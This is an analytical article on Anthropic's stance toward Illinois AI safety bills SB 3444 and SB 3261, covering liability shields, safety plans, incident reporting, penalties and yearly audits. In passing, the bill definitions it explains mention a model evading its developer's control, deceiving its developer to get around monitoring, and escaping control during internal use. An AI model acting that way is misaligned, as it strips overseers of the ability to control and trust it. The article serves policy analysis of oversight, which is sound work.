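Anthropic objected to SB 3444's liability shield, the part of the bill on which OpenAI said it had been silent. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of US state and local government relations, told Munis that the company opposed the bill. He said that good transparency legislation had to ensure "public safety and accountability" and should not give AI companies "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic explained more of its reasoning in what it wrote about other bills.

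### What Anthropic did in Illinois

Anthropic was also working behind the scenes to change or kill the bill, according to Gizmodo, citing WIRED. If Anthropic wanted changes, it presumably had a version in mind that it could accept, but neither Munis nor Gizmodo described one. The Illinois General Assembly lists no amendments to SB 3444, so if Anthropic suggested new wording, no senator filed it.

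The evidence that Anthropic supported SB 3261 is mostly secondhand. Munis and Gizmodo reported the support, but neither quoted the company on the bill, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a statement about it on its website. Supporters and opponents of an Illinois bill can register their positions on a form called a witness slip. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026), the page for the April 9 hearing, covers both bills but displays no slips, and no Anthropic slip on either bill has turned up elsewhere.

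James Hartmann, who handles state and local government affairs for Anthropic, told a House hearing that the company favored the House companion, HB 4705, The Center Square reported. He said companies "at the very forefront" should work with states on disclosing their safety frameworks and the findings of their safety assessments, and on reporting incidents. All three are forms of disclosure, and California and New York already required most of this. The bill's sponsor, Rep. Daniel Didech, told the same hearing that the bill would break new ground on chatbots and child safety, whistleblower protections, and independent audits. Hartmann may have discussed audits too, but there is no mention of them in the reported testimony.

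### The argument against the shield

Fernandez's statement implies, roughly, that publishing safety documents does not by itself make a company accountable, and that SB 3444 would have removed some existing accountability. By this reasoning, a good law should combine disclosure with enforceable duties.

Anthropic had made the first point two years earlier, in letters about California's SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety protocols, and would have let the state sue them. In an August 21 letter to Gov. Gavin Newsom, chief executive Dario Amodei warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval" (Anthropic, 2024). The warning applies to SB 3444, which set no minimum standard for a developer's protocol.

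A published protocol can help victims' lawyers show what a company knew about a danger and what it had promised to do. That evidence is much less useful if the victims cannot sue, so SB 3444 would have weakened the disclosure it was meant to reward. Fernandez also had good reason to judge the bill as transparency legislation, because the Illinois General Assembly's text puts the shield under the heading "Frontier model transparency".

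The phrase "against all liability" exaggerated the shield, which did not cover reckless developers, smaller harms or human-directed cyberattacks. The phrase was accurate only for critical harms caused by a careless developer that had met the bill's conditions.

How much accountability the bill would have removed depends on how well existing law works. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan told senators in April that common-law suits "absolutely are not enough" as AI systems become more powerful, but that they provide "an essential basis" for other laws, Capitol News Illinois reported. On that view, the shield would have removed an incomplete but valuable form of accountability. No court had yet applied tort law to an AI catastrophe of this size, so victims would have lost a reasonable, but not certain, chance of compensation.

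The third step does not follow from the other two. If the shield was the problem, the legislature could have rejected SB 3444 and passed nothing. To justify SB 3261 as well, Anthropic needed to show that the threat of lawsuits alone was too weak or too uncertain to make companies careful. Amodei's letter partly made this case. It called for "harder incentives" than public disapproval. Its possible examples were stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators with an incentive to prevent them, and regulation of insurance.

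The two bills also involved different kinds of accountability, and a legislator could easily want one without the other. In opposing SB 3444, Anthropic was defending companies' accountability to their victims. SB 3261 would have made companies answer to an outside auditor and the attorney general, without giving victims any new right to sue.

### The liability rule Anthropic proposed in 2024

Fernandez did not say in the April 2026 statement which liability rule Anthropic would have preferred. Anthropic could have taken a position on several Illinois proposals. One was HB 5044, the Chatbot Provider Liability Act, which would have created new ways to sue chatbot companies and had the support of the attorney general's office. The House heard the bill alongside HB 4705, and The Center Square reported no position from Anthropic on HB 5044.

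In 2024, Anthropic had been much more specific. In a July 23 letter to the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support SB 1047 as written and proposed a replacement for its main provisions:

1. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not decide its contents.
2. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly enforce honesty and transparency.
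3. If a catastrophe did occur, and flaws in the developer's protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability even if someone else had partly caused the disaster.

Anthropic called the third item the core of its proposal. It argued that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, a court would be right not to blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent that. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers "owe a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic downstream uses" and to take reasonable measures against them.

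The first item closely resembles SB 3444, under which a developer would also have written its own protocol without state standards. But under Anthropic's proposal, a court would have considered the protocol's quality when deciding, after a disaster, whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Under SB 3444, the case would have ended if the protocol covered the listed topics, the developer had followed it before release, and the developer had not been reckless.

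In the earlier example, a company tested its model for help with biological weapons only in English, although all its competitors tested other languages. If an attacker used this gap to injure 100 people, the victims could argue under Anthropic's 2024 proposal that the company's protocol fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the attack. The company might then share liability with the attacker. SB 3444 would have protected the company because it had kept its promise, even though the promise was inadequate.

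The 2024 letter also suggests how SB 3444 could have been amended. The bill could have let a developer offer its protocol as evidence of reasonable care, and let victims argue in response that the protocol was poor. This would still have rewarded careful planning, but without granting immunity. There is no evidence that Anthropic proposed this change in Illinois, but it would have fit the company's earlier position.

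California's legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047. In August, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. He also praised the bill for tying a developer's liability to the quality of its safety protocol. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

### What changed after 2024

In 2025 Anthropic went on to endorse a weaker law, California's SB 53, which had neither outside audits nor a new liability rule. Anthropic called it "a solid path" toward developing AI governance thoughtfully. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that in December the company became the first major technology firm to release a plan for complying with the law. Anthropic argued at the time that the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments.

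SB 53 offered less than the "harder incentives" Amodei had asked for a year earlier, but it penalized companies that broke its rules and left victims free to sue under existing law. Anthropic could therefore support SB 53 and oppose SB 3444 without contradicting itself, even though both bills relied heavily on companies' own safety documents.

The company's position on enforcement before any harm changed much more. In the July 2024 letter, it warned that California might "simply be wrong" about how to prevent catastrophes, and asked the state to drop a proposed new agency for frontier models. Anthropic said its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Two years later, in its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended that a government agency oversee developers, and that there ultimately be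 some way to block or deter dangerous releases.

| | July 2024 proposal | SB 3261, which Anthropic backed in April 2026 | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | None in the main proposal | Yearly audit | Regular review by an independent evaluator |
| State action before harm | Only for failing to publish or follow a protocol, false statements, or imminent catastrophic risk | Civil penalties | Penalties, and options for blocking or deterring dangerous releases |
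| Liability after a catastrophe | Shared by the developer if flaws in its protocol contributed | Existing law | Existing state claims, with no immunity for following federal rules |

Anthropic attributed the change to faster progress in AI. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the framework, noted that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year. The company wrote that state transparency laws had been worth supporting, but that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". In 2024, Amodei had told Newsom that detailed rules might make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years. The new framework came 22 months later. Best practices may not have matured that much by then, since Anthropic acknowledged in the framework that a mature system of independent evaluation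 did not yet exist.

Supporting audits was a smaller change for Anthropic, which had already listed third-party auditors in August 2024 as one way to make regulation adaptable. It worried about SB 1047's audits because they would cover every requirement in the bill, including its vague "reasonable care" language, under binding rules from a state agency. SB 3261's audit was closer to what Anthropic could accept, because the auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own plan.

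The company also changed its position on some details. In 2024 it asked California to remove whistleblower rules that covered contractors, arguing that they could extend to food vendors. Its 2026 framework would protect contractors who report safety concerns. Anthropic had also asked California to extend the incident reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. Cutinello reported that SB 3261 allowed 15 days for most critical incidents. In May, however, Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which Moore said had a 72-hour deadline. Its own framework went back to 15 days a month later, so Anthropic had probably accepted the shorter deadline as a compromise.

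Anthropic's documents are fairly consistent on liability. The June framework recommends that compliance with federal rules should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. SB 3444 would have allowed something close to that, because one way to earn its liability shield was to sign an agreement with a federal agency. However, the framework only preserves the lawsuits that state law already allows, and does not revive the 2024 proposal that a developer should share liability when a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic had become less specific about what a developer should owe after a disaster, although it was more willing to let the government act to prevent one.

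### Whether Anthropic was acting out of self-interest

Munis described the Illinois dispute as the latest round in a feud between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives had publicly criticized each other's approach. Gizmodo was sympathetic to Anthropic's position but wrote that some of the company's positions on safety "come down to marketing". Anthropic sells its models partly on a reputation for caution, so it would likely have wanted to be seen opposing an unpopular bill that OpenAI had publicly backed.

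The terms of the two bills make a simple financial motive less plausible. Anthropic could have qualified for the shield in SB 3444, the bill it opposed. In 2024 it had told Newsom that SB 1047, which used similar thresholds, would affect "larger entities like Anthropic". It already published a safety framework, so qualifying would have cost it little. SB 3261, which it supported, would have required it to pay for an audit every year, and that bill's chatbot rules would probably have covered Claude too.

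A skeptic could reply that Anthropic may have opposed the shield to keep an advantage over less careful rivals. Suppose Anthropic expected negligence suits to cost it $2 million a year on average, and expected a less careful competitor to pay $10 million. The shield would save the competitor $8 million a year more than it saved Anthropic, so Anthropic might prefer to go without it. This is possible, but it requires Anthropic to believe that it is the more careful company. Liability is supposed to give careful companies this advantage, so even if Anthropic had this motive, it would be a weak argument for the shield.

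A better objection is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies, which could help the largest developers keep their lead. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02% from one that earns $10 billion. SB 3261 limited this problem by requiring audits only of frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The burden on smaller companies would have come from the bill's chatbot rules, which applied from $25 million in revenue. Anthropic supported those rules too, and a small chatbot company could reasonably complain that a large competitor had endorsed rules that were easier for the competitor to afford.

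Anthropic also spent money on AI politics outside Illinois. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, an opposing political action committee, planned to spend $125 million in support of lighter regulation. The size of Anthropic's donation suggests that its position in Illinois was part of a long-term strategy, though such a strategy could serve the company's reputation as well as safety.

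Anthropic risked little by opposing SB 3444 and giving up the protection it offered, because the bill was unlikely to pass. Gabriel Weil, who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible". His criticism shows that the objection to the liability shield did not depend on rivalry with OpenAI, but it doesn't establish why Anthropic objected.

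Anthropic's later actions are somewhat better evidence. When OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May, Anthropic supported it too, although it could have set itself apart by holding out for SB 3261. The two companies then disagreed over a stricter Massachusetts proposal, which would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic was most likely the company in favor, since its June framework recommends regular independent evaluation.

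In October 2026, safety advocates complained that Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's opposition to a liability shield in Illinois is therefore limited evidence of how much power it wants governments to have over its own models.

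## What SB 3261 would have required of AI companies

SB 3261, the bill Anthropic backed, would have required large AI companies to do much of what SB 3444 only rewarded. It would also have limited which models a developer could use or release and required a yearly outside audit. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists no amendments, so this section relies on the text Sen. Mary Edly-Allen filed in February. The act would have taken effect on January 1, 2027.

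### Which companies the bill covered

SB 3261 would have placed the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained or started to train a frontier model. Smaller frontier developers would have had only a few duties, and universities would have been exempt for academic research. If a developer sold all its rights in a model, the bill would have treated the buyer as the developer.

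Large chatbot providers would have had separate duties. A company qualified if it and its affiliates had at least $25 million in annual revenue and it offered people in Illinois a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. It did not need to have trained the model behind the chatbot. A general-purpose assistant that teenagers use for homework would probably count, while a tool for radiologists would not. A company that trained frontier models and also ran a popular chatbot would have had both sets of duties.

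| | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer | Large chatbot provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | On catastrophic risk | None | On child safety |
| Limits on using or releasing models | Yes | No | No |
| Incidents to report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Child safety incidents |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months | No | No |
| Anonymous channel for employees | Yes | No | No |
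| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | None stated | $50,000 |

Zack Kahn of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, raised the patchwork objection on behalf of startups at a House hearing on the companion bill, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). The revenue and user thresholds would at least have exempted the smallest companies. They would also have left some children unprotected, because a chatbot company with $10 million in revenue or 300,000 users would have had no duties, however dangerous its product.

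### Catastrophic risk

The Illinois General Assembly's text defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model would materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster had to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price did not count as property damage. The model also had to contribute in one of these ways:

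- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision; or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excluded information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere. A model that repeated a chemistry textbook's description of a nerve agent would not have met the definition, though one that corrected a novice's failed attempts to make the agent might have. The definition also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

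Like SB 3444's definition of critical harm, this one left out cyberattacks that people direct step by step.

### Child safety risk

The bill defined a child safety risk as a material and foreseeable risk that a chatbot would treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing harm if a human did it. The harm had to be either death or bodily injury, including through self-harm, or damage to mental health that amounted to severe emotional distress.

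If a 15-year-old told a chatbot about a plan for suicide and the chatbot encouraged it, that would fit the definition, because a person who did the same would be at least reckless. Misstating the dose of a cold medicine probably would not fit, because the same mistake by a person would usually be negligence at most.

The trade group NetChoice objected to this kind of language. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) argued that what severely distresses one child may not distress another, so almost any upsetting conversation might create liability. Bos was testifying against SB 315, but the version that passed the Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not define child safety risk. The criticism fits SB 3261 better, but it overstates the problem because SB 3261 would also have required the chatbot's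 behavior to be the equivalent of intentional or reckless harm.

### The safety plan

Every large frontier developer and large chatbot provider had to write a public safety and child protection plan, publish it on its website and comply with it. A large frontier developer's plan had to describe in detail how the company:

- sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
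- reduces the risks it finds;
- reviews those risks and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess risks and precautions;
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering; and
- manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around oversight or speeding up AI research in a dangerous way.

The bill would have required a chatbot provider's plan to explain how the provider assesses child safety risks, reduces them and uses third parties to check its work. Both kinds of plan would also have had to cover how the company uses national and international standards, updates the plan, responds to safety incidents, and uses internal governance to make sure employees carry out the plan.

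SB 3444's protocol also covered many of these topics, but SB 3261 called for detail where SB 3444 called for a "high-level summary". SB 3261's duty to follow the plan also continued after release, unlike SB 3444's adherence condition.

A company could have changed its plan at any time. If the change was material, it would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public might therefore have learned of a weaker rule up to a month after the company adopted it.

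The bill would also have required large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under their plans by the time they deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model. They could have included these summaries in a system card, the technical report that developers often publish with a model. Chatbot providers would have had to publish similar summaries on child safety whenever they put a new model into a covered chatbot.

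### Limits on using and releasing models

Parts of Section 15 went well beyond the "more transparency" that the bill's findings describe as its purpose. A large frontier developer would have had to write a plan that would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk" if carried out successfully, and put appropriate safeguards in place by the time it deployed a model. It would also have been barred from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose such a risk.

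A company could keep all its promises and still fail to meet the standard these rules set. The developer in the earlier example promised to test only in English whether its model would help with biological weapons, and it did exactly that. Under SB 3261, the attorney general could have argued, even before any attack, that the plan itself was inadequate. The ban on "use" also covered models that a company never released, such as one that wrote code inside the company and might escape its control.

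These limits were not standard in such bills. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which Rep. Doug Fiefia proposed in January, shares much of SB 3261's wording on plans, summaries and incidents but has none of its three requirements about unreasonable risk.

The word "unreasonable" is hard to apply. Bos asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable. SB 3261 contained no number, and a number would not have settled much. A 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is one expected death. Releasing a model without a $500,000 filter that would remove most of that risk looks unreasonable. The same 0.1% might be acceptable if the company has already taken every precaution it can afford and the model would help doctors save many lives. Courts make this kind of judgment in negligence cases, weighing the likelihood and severity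 of harm against the burden of preventing it.

Still, Bos had a point about predictability. A negligence case usually begins after an accident, with evidence of what went wrong. Under SB 3261, a company would have had to judge a remote risk in advance, and the attorney general could have sued over that judgment even if no accident followed. The ban had no exception for honest mistakes, and the bill gave the attorney general no specific power to define "unreasonable" by rule. Careful developers would probably have relied on industry standards and hoped a court would accept them.

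The bill had no comparable requirements for child safety. A chatbot provider had to follow its plan, but the plan did not have to be good enough to prevent unreasonable harm to children, so a provider could have written a weak plan and followed it. The bill also did not ban chatbots that posed a risk of such harm. This difference is surprising because the bill's title includes "child protection."

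### Misleading statements and redactions

SB 3261 would have barred large frontier developers and large chatbot providers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic or child safety risks, how they managed those risks, or whether they followed their plans. The ban would have covered omissions, so a company whose tests showed that a model helped novices culture a pathogen could not have published only the reassuring results from its other tests. Good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances would have been exempt.

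SB 3261 would have let companies black out parts of the documents they published to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Companies would have had to describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they could without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 3444 had neither requirement.

### Reporting a theft of model weights

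Every frontier developer, large or small, had to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering them. The bill listed four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters or steals them, or the developer releases them by accident;
- a catastrophic risk results in more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage;
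- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury or shows a materially higher catastrophic risk; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Under SB 3261, the theft of a frontier model's weights would have been a critical safety incident that a large developer had to report, even if the thief never ran the model and the developer had not released it. The developer would not have had to report the theft of a half-trained model that had used only 6 × 10^25 operations, because it would not yet have been a frontier model.

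The 15 days run from the discovery, so the report is due by March 16. It must give the date of the incident, explain why the incident qualifies, and describe it in "a short and plain statement". The bill did not require the company to explain how the intruder got in or to say what it would do to prevent another theft.

On March 5, investigators find messages in which the thieves discuss using the model to prepare a nerve gas attack that weekend. The theft now poses an imminent risk of death, and the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline was badly worded, because the bill counted the 24 hours from the discovery of the incident. Read literally, it passed on March 2, before the company knew of the danger. A court would more sensibly start the clock on March 5. Telling the police would not replace the report to the attorney general.

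The attorney general could then pass the report to the governor, the General Assembly, the federal government or a state agency, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. Munis described the reporting system as a way to inform legislators and the public, but the bill did not require the attorney general to inform either. It also did not give the attorney general a specific power to order the company to fix its security.

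The company would have broken the law if it reported the theft late, or if it had promised in its plan to keep the weights on isolated servers and had not done so, but the theft alone would not have been a violation. By contrast, the Senate-passed version of SB 315 required companies to report a theft of weights only if it resulted in death or bodily injury.

Chatbot providers would also have had 15 days to report a child safety incident, defined as a minor's death or bodily injury resulting from a child safety risk. The definition of that risk included severe emotional distress, but providers would not have had to report distress alone. Utah's bill made severe distress reportable. The public could also have reported incidents to the Illinois attorney general, so parents would not have had to wait for the company to do so.

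### Internal use and employees

Companies often run their most capable models internally before anyone outside can examine them. SB 3261 would have required large frontier developers to send the attorney general, at least every three months and through a confidential channel, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Despite the word "any", a company could not easily have avoided this duty by making no assessments, because its plan had to describe how it assesses these risks and the company had to follow the plan.

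The bill would also have barred frontier developers and large chatbot providers from using contracts or policies to stop employees from making disclosures that the Illinois Whistleblower Act protects. Large frontier developers would have had to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers or violations, and to send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. They would also have had to share these reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused in a report. In the example of the stolen weights, an engineer who suspected managers of hiding the theft could have reported it anonymously.

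### Penalties

Only the attorney general could have sued for penalties under the act. Depending on severity, a large frontier developer would have faced up to $1 million per violation and a large chatbot provider up to $50,000. Each maximum equals 0.2% of the minimum revenue for that category of company. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, which gives it little reason to hold back a valuable model. Utah's bill would have raised the maximum to $3 million after a developer's first violation.

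The bill did not define what counted as one violation, so if a company reported a theft 30 days late, the attorney general might have claimed one violation or 30. The higher maximum penalty, $1 million, applied to any large frontier developer that "violates this Act", so such a developer might have faced it for breaking the chatbot rules if it also ran a chatbot.

Smaller frontier developers would have had to report critical safety incidents, but the bill's penalty section did not mention them. A developer with $200 million in revenue could have failed to report the theft of its model weights without risking a penalty under the bill. This looks like an oversight, since a stolen model is equally dangerous regardless of its developer's revenue.

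### The attorney general's power to adapt the law

At the House hearing, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project recommended letting the attorney general adapt the law as AI advanced. According to Axios, he said AI models' capabilities double "every 100 to 210 days". At that pace, they would increase about 3- to 13-fold in a year, and a definition based on computing power could soon be out of date.

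Under SB 3261, the attorney general would have reviewed recent developments by January 1, 2028, and every year after that, and could have updated the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer, a large frontier developer and a large chatbot provider. This power was narrower than Wisor's remark might suggest. Updates could have brought companies under the law or released them from it, but could not have added duties, raised penalties or changed the 50-person threshold for a catastrophe.

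The attorney general could also let companies meet parts of the act by complying with a federal law or guidance document, or with another state's law. The other rules had to be substantially equivalent or more protective against catastrophic risk, and the attorney general had to specify which parts of the Illinois act they replaced. A company that chose this option had to declare it, and complied with the act only to the extent that it met the other rules. Reports to the federal government could replace reports to Illinois, but reports to another state could not.

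### Whether families could sue over harm to a child

Munis mistakenly reported that SB 3261 made developers liable for harm to a child. The harms listed in that report are the same as those in the bill's definition of child safety risk, which determined what a company had to plan for.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a 14-year-old to self-harm, and the child is injured. The provider would have owed nothing under the act if it had followed its plan, told the truth about it and reported the injury within 15 days. If it had hidden the injury, the attorney general could have sued it for a penalty of up to $50,000, but the act would have given the family no share of that money.

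SB 3261 had no provisions for the kind of liability Munis described, but another bill before the House did. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), which Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced as HB 5044, would have treated chatbots as products under strict liability. A provider would have been liable for an injury its chatbot caused a user even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. The user could have sued for damages, a court order and attorney's fees.

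SB 3261 did not expressly forbid private suits either. SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act both do, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois courts sometimes find an implied right to sue in a statute that does not mention one. The Illinois Supreme Court has described a four-part test for this:

1. The plaintiff belongs to the group the law was meant to benefit.
2. The law was designed to prevent the plaintiff's injury.
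3. A private suit is consistent with the law's purpose.
4. A private suit is necessary to provide an adequate remedy.

An injured child would have had a good argument on the first two points. The fourth would have been much harder to argue, because the family could already sue for negligence. Illinois courts refused to find an implied right to sue over a leaking underground storage tank partly for that reason, according to the law firm HeplerBroom. A family suing under SB 3261 would probably have failed for the same reason.

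SB 3261 left existing claims in place. It lacked a clause like the one in Utah's bill, which expressly preserved all rights and remedies under other law. But nothing in SB 3261 barred a negligence or product liability suit, and courts do not usually assume that a legislature has abolished common-law claims unless it says so.

### The gap in the child safety rules

The bill's definition of child safety risk was seriously flawed because it covered only a frontier developer's model "when used as part of a covered chatbot operated by the frontier developer". A large chatbot provider did not have to be a frontier developer, so the definition left out chatbots run by providers that were not.

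A company with $40 million in revenue and three million users that built an AI companion on a model rented from a frontier developer would have been a large chatbot provider, so it would have had to publish a plan for child safety risks. But the bill's definition of those risks covered only chatbots operated by frontier developers, so the company's chatbot would not have posed any. If it encouraged a child to self-harm, the company would have had no child safety incident to report. The same would have been true if the company had trained its own model with less than 10^26 operations. Character Technologies, the defendant in the *Garcia* case, would also have been outside the definition unless it had trained a frontier model itself.

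The mistake may have come from shared drafting. Utah's bill has almost the same definition, but it imposes child safety duties only on large frontier developers that operate a covered chatbot, so the definition and the duties match. The Illinois bill extended the duties to other chatbot companies without changing the definition.

A court might have read the definition more broadly than its wording. The section on updating definitions refers to "well-resourced companies developing covered chatbots that may pose child safety risks", which suggests that the drafters meant to cover more companies. The $25 million threshold also makes little sense if the rules apply only to companies that can afford to train a frontier model. A chatbot company fighting a penalty would have replied that the definition was clear, and that the rules still applied to frontier developers with their own chatbots.

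The attorney general could not have fixed the problem by rule, because the office could not update the definition of child safety risk. The legislature would have had to change that definition to cover any model in a chatbot run by a large provider.

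## The yearly outside audit in SB 3261 and the arguments over it

Section 35 of SB 3261 would have made every large frontier developer hire "a reputable third-party auditor" at least once a calendar year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan. New York's legislature had passed a similar rule in its RAISE Act, but the rule disappeared during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

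### What Section 35 required

The company would have chosen the auditor. The bill did not define "reputable" or create a license or approved list for auditors, but it required the auditor to employ or contract with at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one technical expert in the safety of foundation models, the general-purpose models that include frontier models.

The company had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the act, plus any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. That would cover test records and the unredacted versions of published documents. It is less clear whether "materials" included interviews with employees or a chance to run the model. The bill had no procedure for settling disputes over access.

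The auditor's report had to assess:

- whether the company had complied with its plan, and any instances where it had not;
- any parts of the plan that were too unclear for the auditor to judge compliance;
- whether the company's redactions in its published documents were reasonable; and
- whether any of its statements might be false or misleading.

The auditor would have had to list the company's vague promises, although the bill did not require the company to rewrite them. The list would have been useful because a company that expects its promises to be checked has a reason to keep them vague.

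The company had to keep the report for five years and let the attorney general inspect the unredacted version on request, but it did not have to publish the report or send it to anyone. If the report described a broken promise, the attorney general could have sued for a penalty after reading it, and the company could not safely have told the public that it had kept its promises.

Each company had to hire its first auditor by the end of 2027, the act's first year. Because the requirement applied per calendar year, a company could have hired one auditor in January 2027 and the next in December 2028, almost two years later.

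Section 35 required audits only of frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though some accounts of the bill gave the impression that all AI developers would need one. Smaller frontier developers and chatbot providers that had not trained a frontier model were exempt. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network calling audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. Kudon was criticizing SB 315, which had the same revenue threshold, so a startup below it would not have needed an audit under either bill. He made a better point that $500 million becomes a less unusual sum as the industry grows, and the rule may reach companies that legislators did not have in mind. SB 3261 at least let the attorney general update the definition.

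Section 35 referred to a company's "public safety plan", while the rest of the bill used "public safety and child protection plan". A frontier developer with a popular chatbot could therefore have argued that the audit did not cover its promises about children.

### An audit of one promise

Suppose a company promises in its plan to test each new frontier model before release, using 400 English prompts to see whether the model helps novices make biological weapons. It also promises to add safeguards and repeat the test before release if the model gives useful help on more than 5% of the prompts. The company releases four models in one year.

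*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence an auditor would need into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. For this audit, the structural information would include who has the authority to approve a release, and the procedural information would include the written test procedure and internal reports of the results. The auditor would interview the employees who ran the tests for operational evidence, and would ask for the dated logs and a record of the exact version of each model tested for technical evidence. It would also want a complete list of releases, since a company could otherwise show it only the models it had tested properly.

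| Model | What the records show | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A | Useful help on 12 prompts (3%), nine days before release | The company complied |
| B | Useful help on 31 prompts (7.75%), then on 8 (2%) after the company added a filter, all before release | The company complied |
| C | First test six days after release | The company did not comply |
| D | No test, because employees regarded it as an update to model A and not as a "new" model | The plan is too unclear to judge |

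The auditor would next check what the company had published. Suppose its summary for model B blacked out both the prompts and the first score of 7.75%. Hiding the prompts is probably reasonable, because they might help an attacker. The score reveals no dangerous method, so the auditor could well object to that redaction. If the company's website said it tested every new model before release, the auditor would have to report that model C might make the statement false.

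These findings would be useful but late, because Section 35 did not require an audit before a release. The company might have released model C in February and hired the auditor in November.

The audit would also miss the biggest problem with this plan, which is that it tests only in English, as in the earlier examples. The auditor could report full compliance even if model A readily helped novices in another language, or if the company had set its threshold at 50% instead of 5%. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. Section 35 required only the compliance review.

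The attorney general could still have challenged the plan under SB 3261's separate rule on unreasonable risk, but the auditor had no duty to assess that risk. A company might have cited a clean audit in its defense, and a judge would then have had to understand how little the auditor had checked.

### The case for an outside check

Legislators and lobbyists argued over mandatory audits mostly in May 2026, when SB 315 was the bill moving through the legislature. Its audit requirement was similar to the one in SB 3261, so most of the arguments apply to both.

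In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said, "We're in a situation where the AI companies grade their own homework." In the example above, model C's release date was public, but only the company knew when it had run the test. Without an audit, the attorney general would probably have learned of the broken promise only from an employee or after a disaster.

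Having companies publish more information is only a partial substitute for an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can read them in private and tell outsiders what they mean. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done something like this. It reviewed the unredacted version of one safety document and then said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Section 35 would have required much the same check every year. But the company would not have had to publish the result, so the public might not have gained the reassurance that METR's statement offered.

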